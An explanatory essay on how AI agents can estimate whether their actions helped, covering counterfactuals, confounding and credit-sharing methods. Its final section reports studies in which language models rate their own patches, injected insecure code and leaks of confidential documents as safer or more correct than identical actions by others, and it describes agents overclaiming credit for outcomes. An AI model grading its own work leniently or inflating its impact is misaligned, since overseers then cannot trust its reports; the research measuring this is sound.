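# How AI agents judge whether their own actions helped

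## What it means for an action to have made a difference

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to act over many steps, such as searching a database, reading the results and sending an email. Some of these actions are interventions, meaning that they are intended to change an outcome for someone. An agent may coach a student in algebra or direct an unemployed person to a vacancy, and some weeks later the student passes or the job seeker starts work. People who run agents want to know how much the agent contributed to that outcome. Often the agent answers this itself, in the report it writes at the end of a job or in a note it keeps for next time. Statisticians define the effect of an action as the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it, but an agent normally records only what happened.

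Suppose an agent messages people who are looking for work, suggesting vacancies and next steps. Of every 100 people it messages, 44 find a job within three months, but 40 would have found one in that time without the messages. An agent that counts successes would claim all 44 jobs. Those jobs are real, but the count is eleven times the net effect of the messages, which is 4 more people finding a job per 100.

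In 2024, researchers at Rutgers University randomly assigned unemployed people in a New Jersey reemployment program to receive either encouraging text messages or none. *An Impact Evaluation of Motivational Text Messages within New Jersey's Reemployment Services* (Khudododov, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reported that 40.8% of the texted group had work in the second quarter afterwards, compared with 40.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A Los Angeles trial with 5,537 job seekers found a larger gap. According to The People Lab's *Increasing Engagement & Employment Outcomes in Workforce Development Programs* (2022), 9.4% of those who got weekly texts reported having a job at the end, compared with 7.8% of those who got none. The lab's headline figure, "20% more likely", is that gap of 1.6 percentage points divided by 7.8. No AI agent wrote the texts in either trial,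 but the effect would be calculated the same way if one had.

### Two outcomes for each person

For one job seeker, let Y(1) be the outcome if the agent sends the message and Y(0) the outcome if it does not, where the outcome is 1 if the person gets a job within three months and 0 if they don't. These are the person's potential outcomes. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the message led to a job the person would not otherwise have gotten, 0 if it made no difference to whether they got a job, and −1 if it prevented them from getting one.

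*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) uses the term "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. Once the agent has sent the message, Y(1) is the actual outcome and Y(0) is a counterfactual, what would have happened had the agent acted differently or not at all. A more detailed log cannot record Y(0), because that outcome never took place.

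People can still feel sure of both values in some cases. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They are assuming that the light doesn't change by itself, and they would lose that confidence if it had been going on and off all evening. Coding agents mostly work on things that don't change by themselves. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems from the AI company Anthropic, describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs in which a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. If only the agent changes its copy of the code, the state of that code before the repair is a very good stand-in for Y(0). A job seeker's situation before an agent writes to them is a worse stand-in, because they send applications, hear from old colleagues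 and get called to interviews whether or not the agent writes.

For a group there is a way through. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over everyone in the group. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04.

The middle expression no longer needs two outcomes from one person because, as Holland pointed out, some people can supply the first average and other people the second. Whether the comparison is valid then depends on how people end up in each group, which is why experimenters prefer to assign them at random.

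What the average gives up is any knowledge of who benefited. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with an imaginary family of twenty Greek gods and heart transplants. Ten would die if all twenty had the operation and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would kill six who would have lived and save six who would have died. The 4 per 100 in the job example could likewise come about in different ways:

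| What would happen to the person | If no one is harmed | If some are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Finds work with or without the message | 40 | 34 |
| Finds work only with the message | 4 | 10 |
| Finds work only without the message | 0 | 6 |
| Finds no work either way | 56 | 50 |

Both columns give 44 jobs with the message and 40 without, so we can't use those totals to distinguish the columns. If an agent hears from one of the 44 people who got jobs after its message, the chance that the message caused that job is one in eleven in the left column and closer to one in four in the right. The harm shown in the table can also happen in practice. In *Motivating Job Seekers*, Cockx, Egebark and colleagues (2026) tested two series of motivational emails on 200,720 newly unemployed people in Sweden. The gentler series slightly reduced the number of job applications, and after a year the share of its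 recipients who had left unemployment was 0.4 percentage points lower than among people who got neither series.

Anyone using the definition must also specify the action and the alternative against which its effect is measured. "No message" can mean silence or the usual service. In New Jersey it meant the usual service, which had come to include appointment reminders by text, so the trial measured what encouragement added to reminders. "The message" can be ambiguous too. Hernán and Robins note that a patient might survive a transplant by one surgeon and die under another, in which case "the effect of a transplant" has no single meaning. This problem is unusually severe for a language model that writes a fresh message for each person.

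Interference occurs when treating one person changes the outcome for another. If the agent sends two people after the same vacancy, one may take a job the other would have gotten. If the person who loses out is someone the agent never messaged, the 4 per 100 overstates how much the agent helped job seekers as a whole.

### Base rates and confounders

The 40% in the example is a base rate, which is how often the good outcome occurs without the intervention. People often recover, find work and pass exams without an agent's help, and some who ask for help at a low point were about to improve anyway (regression to the mean). When the base rate is high, most of the successes an agent counts would have happened without it.

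The share of people who improve without help also depends on how long one waits. In the Swedish trial, 46.2% of the people who got no motivational emails had left unemployment within four months, 63.1% within seven months and 81.7% within a year. An agent that had sent the emails and counted how many recipients left unemployment would have seen its total rise past 80 per 100 just by checking later, but the emails would not have caused that rise.

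Base rates also change over time, so an improvement that follows an action may have another cause. In the year before the New Jersey trial, 78% of people in the program attended their first appointment. Attendance rose to 90% around the time the encouraging texts went out, but the texts don't appear to explain the rise. In the trial, 89.6% of participants assigned to get the texts attended, compared with 90.7% of those who did not get them. Khudododov and colleagues suggest that the state's new reminders may account for the increase. When several causes did contribute to a result, dividing the credit among them is a further problem.

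Because some people would succeed anyway, an agent might compare the people it messaged with people it did not. A confounder, something that influences both whether the agent acts and how things turn out, can distort this comparison. Suppose the invented agent writes first to people who have logged in that week and completed their profiles. These people are searching hard, and people who search hard tend to find work sooner. If 44 in 100 of the people it messaged find a job and only 30 in 100 of the others do, the agent claims an effect of 14 points. The messages account for four of those points, and the other ten arise because the people it messaged were already more likely to find work.

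A confounder can also make a harmless action look harmful. UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect*, course notes on Hernán and Robins, returns to the example of the twenty gods, for whom the transplant makes no difference on average. Yet the death rate is 0.54 among those who had a transplant and 0.43 among those who did not.

The New Jersey data contain a comparison of this kind. Among people assigned to get texts, 43.7% of those whose texts began on or before the day of their first appointment were employed in the second quarter, against 33.0% of those whose texts began later. Chance determined who got texts, but not when the texts began relative to the appointment, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For timing to explain the whole gap, late texts would have had to push employment well below the 40.3% found among people who got no texts, which is hard to believe of a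 few friendly lines about career coaches. An agent reading its own log might still attribute the whole gap of more than ten percentage points to early messages.

### Did the work, did it well, changed something

Agents and the people who use them often treat three separate questions as one: whether the agent did the work, whether it did the work well, and whether the work changed anything for the person it was meant to help. A yes to one is weak evidence about the others, but a summary such as "successfully helped 44 job seekers" seems to answer all three.

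One of the 40 who would have found work anyway might be a warehouse worker whose former employer has already decided to call her back. The agent sends her an accurate, polite message about a vacancy that suits her. She reads it, thanks the agent, and two weeks later goes back to her old job. The agent did its work well, but it didn't change whether she is employed. A clumsy message with a dead link, on the other hand, might lead someone to a job by prompting them to phone a friend who happens to be hiring.

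The same thing happened with an entire program in New Jersey. The researchers based the wording of their texts on published research about what makes public services burdensome, and the state's labor department approved it. They sent the texts, and only 17 of about 1,600 phone numbers proved invalid, but employment did not measurably change.

Policy evaluators routinely separate how a policy was carried out from what difference it made. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's handbook on evaluation, calls these process evaluation and impact evaluation. Its 2011 edition phrased them as "How was the policy delivered?" and "What difference did the policy make?" Tests of AI agents mostly cover delivery. Anthropic's guide separates what an agent writes from the state it leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the test is whether the database contains a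 reservation. This is a valuable check on whether the agent did the work. For quality, the guide cites the video-editing company Descript, which grades its agent on not breaking things, doing what the user asked, and doing it well. The booking test does not cover whether the traveler would have booked the same flight without help. That question hardly matters for a booking tool, since the user asked for a booking and got one, but it matters a great deal when an action is meant to leave someone better off.

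Signs of engagement are easy to mistake for evidence that an action made a difference. In the Swedish trial, neither series of motivational emails helped job seekers find jobs. Yet job seekers opened 72% of the emails in the groups for which Cockx and colleagues had figures, and both series led slightly more people to file their compulsory monthly activity reports.

Human institutions made this mistake long before agents did. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) studied a large American job-training program that monitored its centers by short-run results, and found that those measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to long-run effects. Heckman and colleagues later observed that every such system they knew of used levels of short-term outcomes, the equivalent of the 44, rather than the value the program had added.

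### What an agent has to judge with

A language-model agent judges its effect from text, mainly the transcript. This is the complete record of a run, including the model's outputs and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The job-search agent's transcript includes the messages it wrote and the mail server's confirmation that each was sent. This is good evidence that the agent did the work, and some evidence of how well it did it. The agent may also have notes from earlier runs, which contain its conclusions at the time, including any mistaken ones.

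Only some people reply to an agent's messages. Someone who doesn't reply could have found a job or lost their phone, and those who do reply may differ from the rest. Even official surveys can get few replies. In a Swedish survey, only about one in ten of those invited answered, and the researchers could measure job finding for everyone only because they had the employment service's registers. An agent whose run ended in the week it sent the messages may never learn what happened three months later.

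Asking people whether help made a difference may not reveal whether it did. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared participants' judgments of three American employment programs with effects estimated with the help of experiments. It found essentially no relationship in two programs and a modest one in the third, which it attributed to a better-worded question. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020), an earlier paper on one of the programs, found that people's ratings did follow how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards and how much things had improved since before. Participants seem to judge much as an agent would, from what they can see. In Los Angeles, about 80% of the people who got the texts called them helpful, and the gain in employment was 1.6 percentage points. These results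 are compatible because a message may be pleasant and useful without leading to a job.

The agent seldom has any record of the people it left alone. Its transcript begins when it acts and doesn't include anyone it never messaged. We know the figure of 40 only because the example is invented. A working agent knows about the 44 at best, and often only about those among them who wrote back.

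## Dividing credit among several causes

Even an agent that knew what would have happened without its action might not know how much credit to take, because someone else may have helped too. Suppose an AI agent texts a job seeker a reminder about an interview, a caseworker also phones about it, and the job seeker goes. Lawyers, philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have all proposed ways to measure what the reminder contributed. These measures can give different results even when everyone agrees on the facts.

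### The but-for test

Lawyers often use the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This amounts to the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), with everything else unchanged, including the caseworker's call.

If the job seeker never answered the caseworker's call and would have forgotten the interview without the text reminder, the reminder's but-for credit is 1. The test fails when either the reminder or the call would have been enough. Each then gets a credit of 0, because the other would still have gotten the job seeker to the interview, even though the job seeker would have stayed at home with neither. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. If both were necessary, perhaps because the text gave the address and the call persuaded the job seeker to go, each gets a credit of 1 for the same interview.

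Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so none was a cause by the but-for test. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that voter's vote decisive. Five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, it would be 1 for each of the six who voted for the winner, because their votes would already be decisive.

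When either the reminder or the call would have been enough, removing the call makes the reminder decisive. That is one change, so the reminder's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and the call's is the same. When both were necessary, each is already decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees are not shares of a whole, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the 11–0 election, they add up to 11/6.

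*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the definition of causation behind this measure with NESS, a test from legal theory. Under NESS, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. If the reminder and the call would each have been enough alone, both count as causes. But NESS only determines whether something was a cause, not how much it contributed.

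The job seeker might read the text and set out before the caseworker phones. The reminder's but-for credit is still 0, because the call would have worked, yet the reminder is plainly what made the person go. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's reaches it first. They give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, distinguishes being part of how an event came about from making a difference to whether it occurs. A click on the link in the reminder is good evidence only of the first.

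### Shapley values

Anyone with a fixed sum to share out needs credits that add up to the total. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always does. Let v(S) be the result that a group of contributors S would achieve without the others. Now imagine the contributors joining one at a time, with each getting credit for whatever the result gains when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders in which they could join:

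φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of them in group S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out contributor i. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the contributors in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two contributors can be added in only two orders, so *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses Shapley values to share rewards between language-model agents, averages what an agent achieves alone and what it adds to the other's work. If either the reminder or the call would have been enough on its own, the reminder adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is 1/2. If both were necessary, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is again 1/2.

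The same method works for larger totals. Suppose that over a month the reminders alone bring 10 extra people to interviews, the calls alone bring 20, and the two together bring 50. The but-for credit is 50 − 20 = 30 for the reminders and 50 − 10 = 40 for the calls, a total of 70 when only 50 extra people came. The Shapley values are (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for the reminders and (20 + 40)/2 = 30 for the calls, which add up to 50.

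| Credit for reminder and call | Either is enough | Both are necessary | 10 alone, 20 alone, 50 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for credit | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 30 and 40 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | applies only to single events |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 20 and 30 |

The Shapley values are the same whether either action alone was enough or both were necessary. Someone who learns only that the reminder's share was 1/2 can't tell whether the job seeker would have missed the interview without it.

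In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) defends the formula by pointing to four of its properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate projects can be added together. No other rule has all four properties. The third property doesn't follow from the other three, though Sempere suggests it might. Dividing every total equally satisfies the other three but still gives credit to people who added nothing.

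Using the formula also requires knowing what every possible group would have achieved, and most of those groups never acted alone. Ten contributors form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. In practice, people estimate the value from a sample.

A harder problem is deciding who counts as one contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people that vaccinates 30% of them, until a charity's reminders raise the figure to 35%. The reminders would be useless without the vaccines, so the charity's Shapley value is half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, or 250,000. If everyone does the same things but we count the government as ten organizations, all of them indispensable, the charity's value drops to about 45,000.

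The interview example has the same problem, since the job seeker also had to turn up. If the job seeker is counted as a third contributor and the reminder and the call were both necessary, each of the three gets 1/3. If either the reminder or the call was enough, the job seeker gets 2/3 and the reminder and the call get 1/6 each. An agent's reported share of the credit therefore means little unless the agent also names the other contributors.

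### The probability that the action was necessary

So far we have assumed that we know what would have happened without the reminder or the call. For a real person we usually don't, but we may be able to estimate how likely an action is to have made the difference. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. PN applies the but-for test to a past case under uncertainty.

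If the running example's figures, 44 jobs per 100 people with the message and 40 without, come from a comparison in which chance decided who got one, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

(0.44 − 0.40)/0.44 ≤ PN ≤ min(0.44, 0.60)/0.44

or about 9% to 100%. The lower bound is the one in eleven that holds if the message never costs anyone a job. The upper bound would require a very strange message, one that got jobs for 44 people who would otherwise have had none and cost 40 others the jobs they would have found. This is hard to believe, but more data of the same kind could not rule it out.

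For the Los Angeles texting trial, the same formula gives a lower bound of 1.6/9.4, or 17%. Most recipients who reported a job would have had one anyway, unless the texts also kept many people out of work.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure to the defendant's product or conduct more than doubled the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl show that when there is no confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 50%, which fits the legal standard of "more probable than not". The rule is cautious because PN can exceed 50% even when the risk less than doubles. The agent's message would not meet this rule, since it multiplies the chance of a job by only 1.1.

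Confounding distorts PN too. If the agent compared the 44 in 100 people who found work after its message with the 30 in 100 who found work among those it chose not to message, it would get a PN of 14/44, or 32%. Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding brings this back to 9%, but it assumes that the message harms no one and requires an estimate of how many people would have found work if the agent had messaged nobody. PN also doesn't divide credit, because if the reminder and the call were both necessary, each has a PN of 100%.

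### Choosing what to do and sharing out credit

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that people make bad choices when they try to maximize their share of a result. He imagines a hundred miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere alone. If the fifth person joins, their share is 100/5 = 20 lives, which seems better than ten. But the four would save all the miners anyway, so by joining them the fifth person lets ten people die without saving anyone else.

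Shares can also be too low. In another of Parfit's cases, only four people are available to rescue a hundred, all four are needed, and I could instead save fifty people elsewhere. My share of the hundred is 25, so I would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die. Simple Shapley calculations give the same shares, 20 in the earlier case and 25 in this one. Parfit's remedy is to compare everything that would happen under each choice. On this view, each of the four rescuers saves a hundred lives, which Parfit accepts because each does so with the others' help.

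This view has trouble with overdetermination. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither shooter made the victim worse off. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so we can't blame bystanders by adding them to it. Petersson argues that we count the shooters as members in the first place because each shot was causally connected to the death, so membership itself is not what makes the act wrong.

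Sempere argues that when effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, judge themselves by but-for credit, which they call counterfactual impact, they can reduce the total good they do. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both give to P, each can claim all 15 units, because P needs both gifts. Each could claim only 10 by funding Q or R, so but-for credit favors P, even though funding Q and R would do 20 units in total. Shapley values credit each donor with 7.5 units for giving to P and 10 for funding Q or R, which favors funding Q and R.

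One reply is that Alice should consider more carefully what Bob would do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) argues this using the example of a rescue mission that fails if anyone drops out. If Alice leaves P, Bob's money is useless there, so he will presumably move to R. Leaving would then raise the total from 15 to 20, so counterfactual reasoning supports it. If Bob has already paid and can't get his money back, Alice should complete P, because that adds 15 units and Q would add only 10. A simple comparison of her Shapley shares, 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, would instead favor Q. Parfit had earlier discussed coordination problems of this kind, and held that doing the best act available to you is not enough if you belong to a group that could do better and you could persuade it to.

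*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* is a blog post that favors Shapley values. In the discussion under it, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests applying them only to people whose decisions are still open. He would treat commitments that nobody can change as part of the circumstances. If only one person's decision is still open, that person's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. The post's author agrees but thinks that big funders' decisions are nearly always open, because these funders give year after year and adjust to one another.

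A commenter there describes a case where Shapley values still go wrong. Three teams can each spend 2 units on an approach that has an independent 50% chance of working, and success by at least one team is worth 8. One or two teams would produce an expected net gain of 2, but all three would produce only 1. Each team's Shapley value is 1/3, so if each goes ahead whenever its value is above zero, all three will. A defender replies that a team should compare its value with what it could get from other projects, rather than with zero. The commenter proposes that the teams talk and agree that one will stay out.

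A reader of the 2026 essay points out that dividing credit and deciding what to do are different tasks, and that separating them removes much of the disagreement. Suppose an employment office has a bonus of 50 units to divide, one for each extra person who came to an interview. It can't pay out but-for credits, which add up to 70, but it can pay out Shapley shares of 20 and 30, which add up to exactly 50. If the office is instead deciding whether to keep the reminders next month, and they cost the equivalent of 25 interviews, it should use the but-for figure, because attendance would fall by 30 without them. If it used the Shapley share of 20, it would cancel a service worth keeping.

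Payment rules also affect what people do next. An office that pays half a unit for every reminder, even when the call alone would have been enough, encourages its contractors to duplicate each other's work.

An agent may have to choose before it knows what the caseworker will do. If either a reminder or a call from the caseworker is enough, and there is a 50% chance of a call, the expected effect of sending a reminder is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. The degree of blame here is 3/4, because the reminder's responsibility would be 1 without a call and 1/2 with a call. This may be a fair basis for judging the agent's conduct, but the agent should use the expected effect of 1/2 to decide whether a reminder is worth sending.

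### Credit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, runs into the same problem when several agents work as a team and get a single reward. An agent that receives the team's reward may learn to repeat an action that did nothing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* by Wolpert and Tumer proposes rewarding each agent with the change in the team's result that would have arisen if the agent "had never existed". Researchers now call rewards of this type difference rewards:

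D = r(everyone's actions) − r(the same actions, with this agent's replaced by a default)

This is but-for credit with a specified alternative, and the agents' credits need not add up to the team's total. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains why it is still useful. The agent's own choice does not affect the second term, so any choice that raises D also raises the team's reward. When the caseworker is going to call and the call is enough, D is 0 for sending a reminder, and the agent should learn that the reminder adds nothing. If the caseworker stopped calling, D for the next reminder would be 1.

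Calculating D usually takes a simulator that can work out what the team would have achieved with the default action, and it is often unclear what the default should be. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, avoids both difficulties. It trains a network called a critic to estimate Q, the total reward to expect from a given situation and set of actions. It then compares the agent's actual choice with the average of the choices the agent might have made, holding the others' actions fixed:

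Aᵃ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

Here s is the situation, u is everyone's actions, u⁻ᵃ is the actions of everyone except agent a, and πᵃ(u′) is the probability that agent a chooses action u′. Suppose the reminder and the call are both necessary, the caseworker calls, and the agent sends reminders half the time. Then Q is 1 with a reminder and 0 without, the average is 0.5, and sending a reminder scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent always sent reminders, the average would be 1 and sending one would score 0, even though the interview depended on the reminder just as much. The score is useful for improving the agent's behavior, but it doesn't measure how much the agent helped. In tests on combat in the video game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods of its type.

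Language-model agents complicate this because their actions are whole messages, and nobody can list all the alternatives. If a team communicates only in text, though, researchers can go back and try some of them. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) return the team to the point just before a message, substitute another message that the same agent might have written, and let the rest of the team finish the job. They repeat this several times for each alternative and compare its average score with the average for the others. They point out that simply deleting an agent's message measures the value of having that agent on the team rather than the value of what it wrote.

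The main test used a team in which one agent plans the solution to a math problem and another carries it out. With four reruns per alternative, the method's ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on sixteen reruns, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such reference rankings. A critic trained on the same runs to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. Prediction was therefore much less accurate than trying the alternatives, even in a small team working on problems with definite answers.

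Rerunning is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if any random parts can be drawn afresh. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when the result depends on an outside world that text can't restore. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) makes comparisons more precise by keeping chance events the same in the actual and alternative runs, but it requires tools whose outputs are always the same or have been saved. A job seeker can't unread a text message, so these methods can't establish whether a reminder got anyone to an interview, though they can establish which agent in a team improved its wording.

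Better ways of dividing credit have so far brought uneven gains in training. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Thinker, which reasons about a math problem, with a Solver, which answers it. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone. The Solver can't be credited this way, because without it there is no answer to score. Across four models, this method raised accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. On AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems, it raised accuracy for three of the models and lowered it from 57.5% to 45% for the other.

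*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports a larger improvement, averaging 14% over earlier multi-agent methods, from a reward that includes a Shapley-based share for each agent. The reward also includes a shared score for accuracy and a separate one for using tools well, so the 14% improvement doesn't isolate the Shapley share's contribution.

Li and colleagues also had the Thinker and the Solver each rate their own work and their partner's. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings could adjust this reward by at most 0.2. For a pair built on two different models, accuracy on the 500 problems was 87.4% with the ratings, compared with 87.2% under the shared reward. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.5% on AMC23, a difference of four problems, and fell from 27.9% to 25.4% on a set of university-level science questions.

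## How agents rate an action they took themselves

Developers often ask an agent to judge its own work, usually in the same conversation in which it did the work. For example, a coding agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to a program, and then reviews it before anyone accepts it. The job-search agent could likewise grade its own messages at the end of a run. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is named for its finding that language models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own than when they see the identical action in a new conversation.

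### One action in three conversations

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate actions in three formats. In the fresh-context format, the action appears in the user's message, normally with no stated author. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in one of the model's earlier responses, and the user then asks for a rating. The researchers could also insert someone else's action into an earlier response, so that it appeared to be the model's own. This let them separate the effect of how the conversation presents an action from the effect of having produced it.

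The tests covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none newer than August 2025. In some of the main tasks, models repaired real software and then rated the patches for correctness or security. In others, they did simulated office work in which they could fall for a scam email or leak a confidential document. Smaller tests used multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

The software repairs have a right answer, because a patch either passes the project's tests or fails them. A useful judge gives passing patches higher ratings than failing ones. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one passing patch and one failing patch at random, the AUROC is the probability that the passing one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

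AUROC = P(r_pass > r_fail) + ½ P(r_pass = r_fail)

Here r is the rating. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore put about 1 in every 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with about 8 and 11 in the other two formats. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC for rating GPT-5's patches was still 0.99 when the conversation presented them as Claude's own.

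The AUROC fell because GPT-5's ratings rose mostly for patches that failed. Adding a point to every patch would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged. Good patches may have risen less partly because those already rated close to 10 had little room to rise. An AUROC of 0.99 is also remarkably high for a model that only reads a patch, so the drop may be larger or smaller on other software.

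For the security tests, the researchers planted prompt injections in the code. These were comments, written as if by a maintainer, that called for unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every patch contained a security flaw. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own.

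In a simulation where an agent could forward confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts toward lower risk ratings were five to ten times as common as large shifts toward higher ones. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports a smaller effect when experimenters forced models to click a phishing link. The models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation, so models can be lenient about an action even when they didn't choose it.

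Presenting an action as the model's own does not fully explain the leniency. In the software tests, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had. On essays about ethics that the models had not written, seven of the ten models became harsher on average when the conversation presented the essays as theirs. Khullar and colleagues take this as a sign that models somehow recognize their own work. This can also mislead developers, who often test a judge on a fixed collection of other systems' actions. They could not tell from Claude Sonnet 4's 0.99 how GPT-5 treats its own patches.

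Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. In fresh contexts, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were short and simple. They didn't study agents that work over many turns, or agents whose software condenses a long transcript as they go, and they had only limited evidence on seriously harmful actions that models take on their own. They also didn't establish what causes the bias, but a simple remedy is to copy the action and the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation because the model has to process the text again,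 whereas a follow-up question can reuse processing from the original conversation.

### Preferring one's own work to the alternatives

A judge shows self-attribution bias when its rating of an action changes depending on whether the action is presented as its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output when comparing it with other work. Self-preference is harder to measure, because the judge's own output may actually be better.

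A judge that struggles with a question will sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a better one, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers those of a second model of similar ability. Only the excess in favor of its own answers counts as self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points,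 but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, Chae and colleagues found an average gap of 0.003 points.

Judges then rated selections with labels, some true and some false, showing who had made them. They gave their own selections an average of 4.92 when these were labeled as their own and 4.50 when labeled as another language model's. For selections that came from other models, the averages were 4.91 and 4.48. The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference.

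This result is closer than it seems to that of Khullar and colleagues, who found that stating authorship barely mattered. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues also tested newer models on a matter of taste, where a judge has less evidence than when rating insecure code.

Self-preference persists in some blind tests. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges placed that same answer. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, the gap can't be explained by some models writing better answers. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names would have given little protection. By contrast, in the word-association tests of *Extreme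 Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to favor the name of whichever model they currently identified as. The cues that judges respond to seem to vary by task, which is a good reason to measure the bias in the setting where the judge will work.

### How people credit themselves

An agent can rate its action favorably without claiming that it caused an outcome. The job-search agent could rate its message to the warehouse worker 9 out of 10 and also conclude, correctly, that she would have gone back to her old job without it. To claim credit, the agent has to make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people make such claims about themselves.

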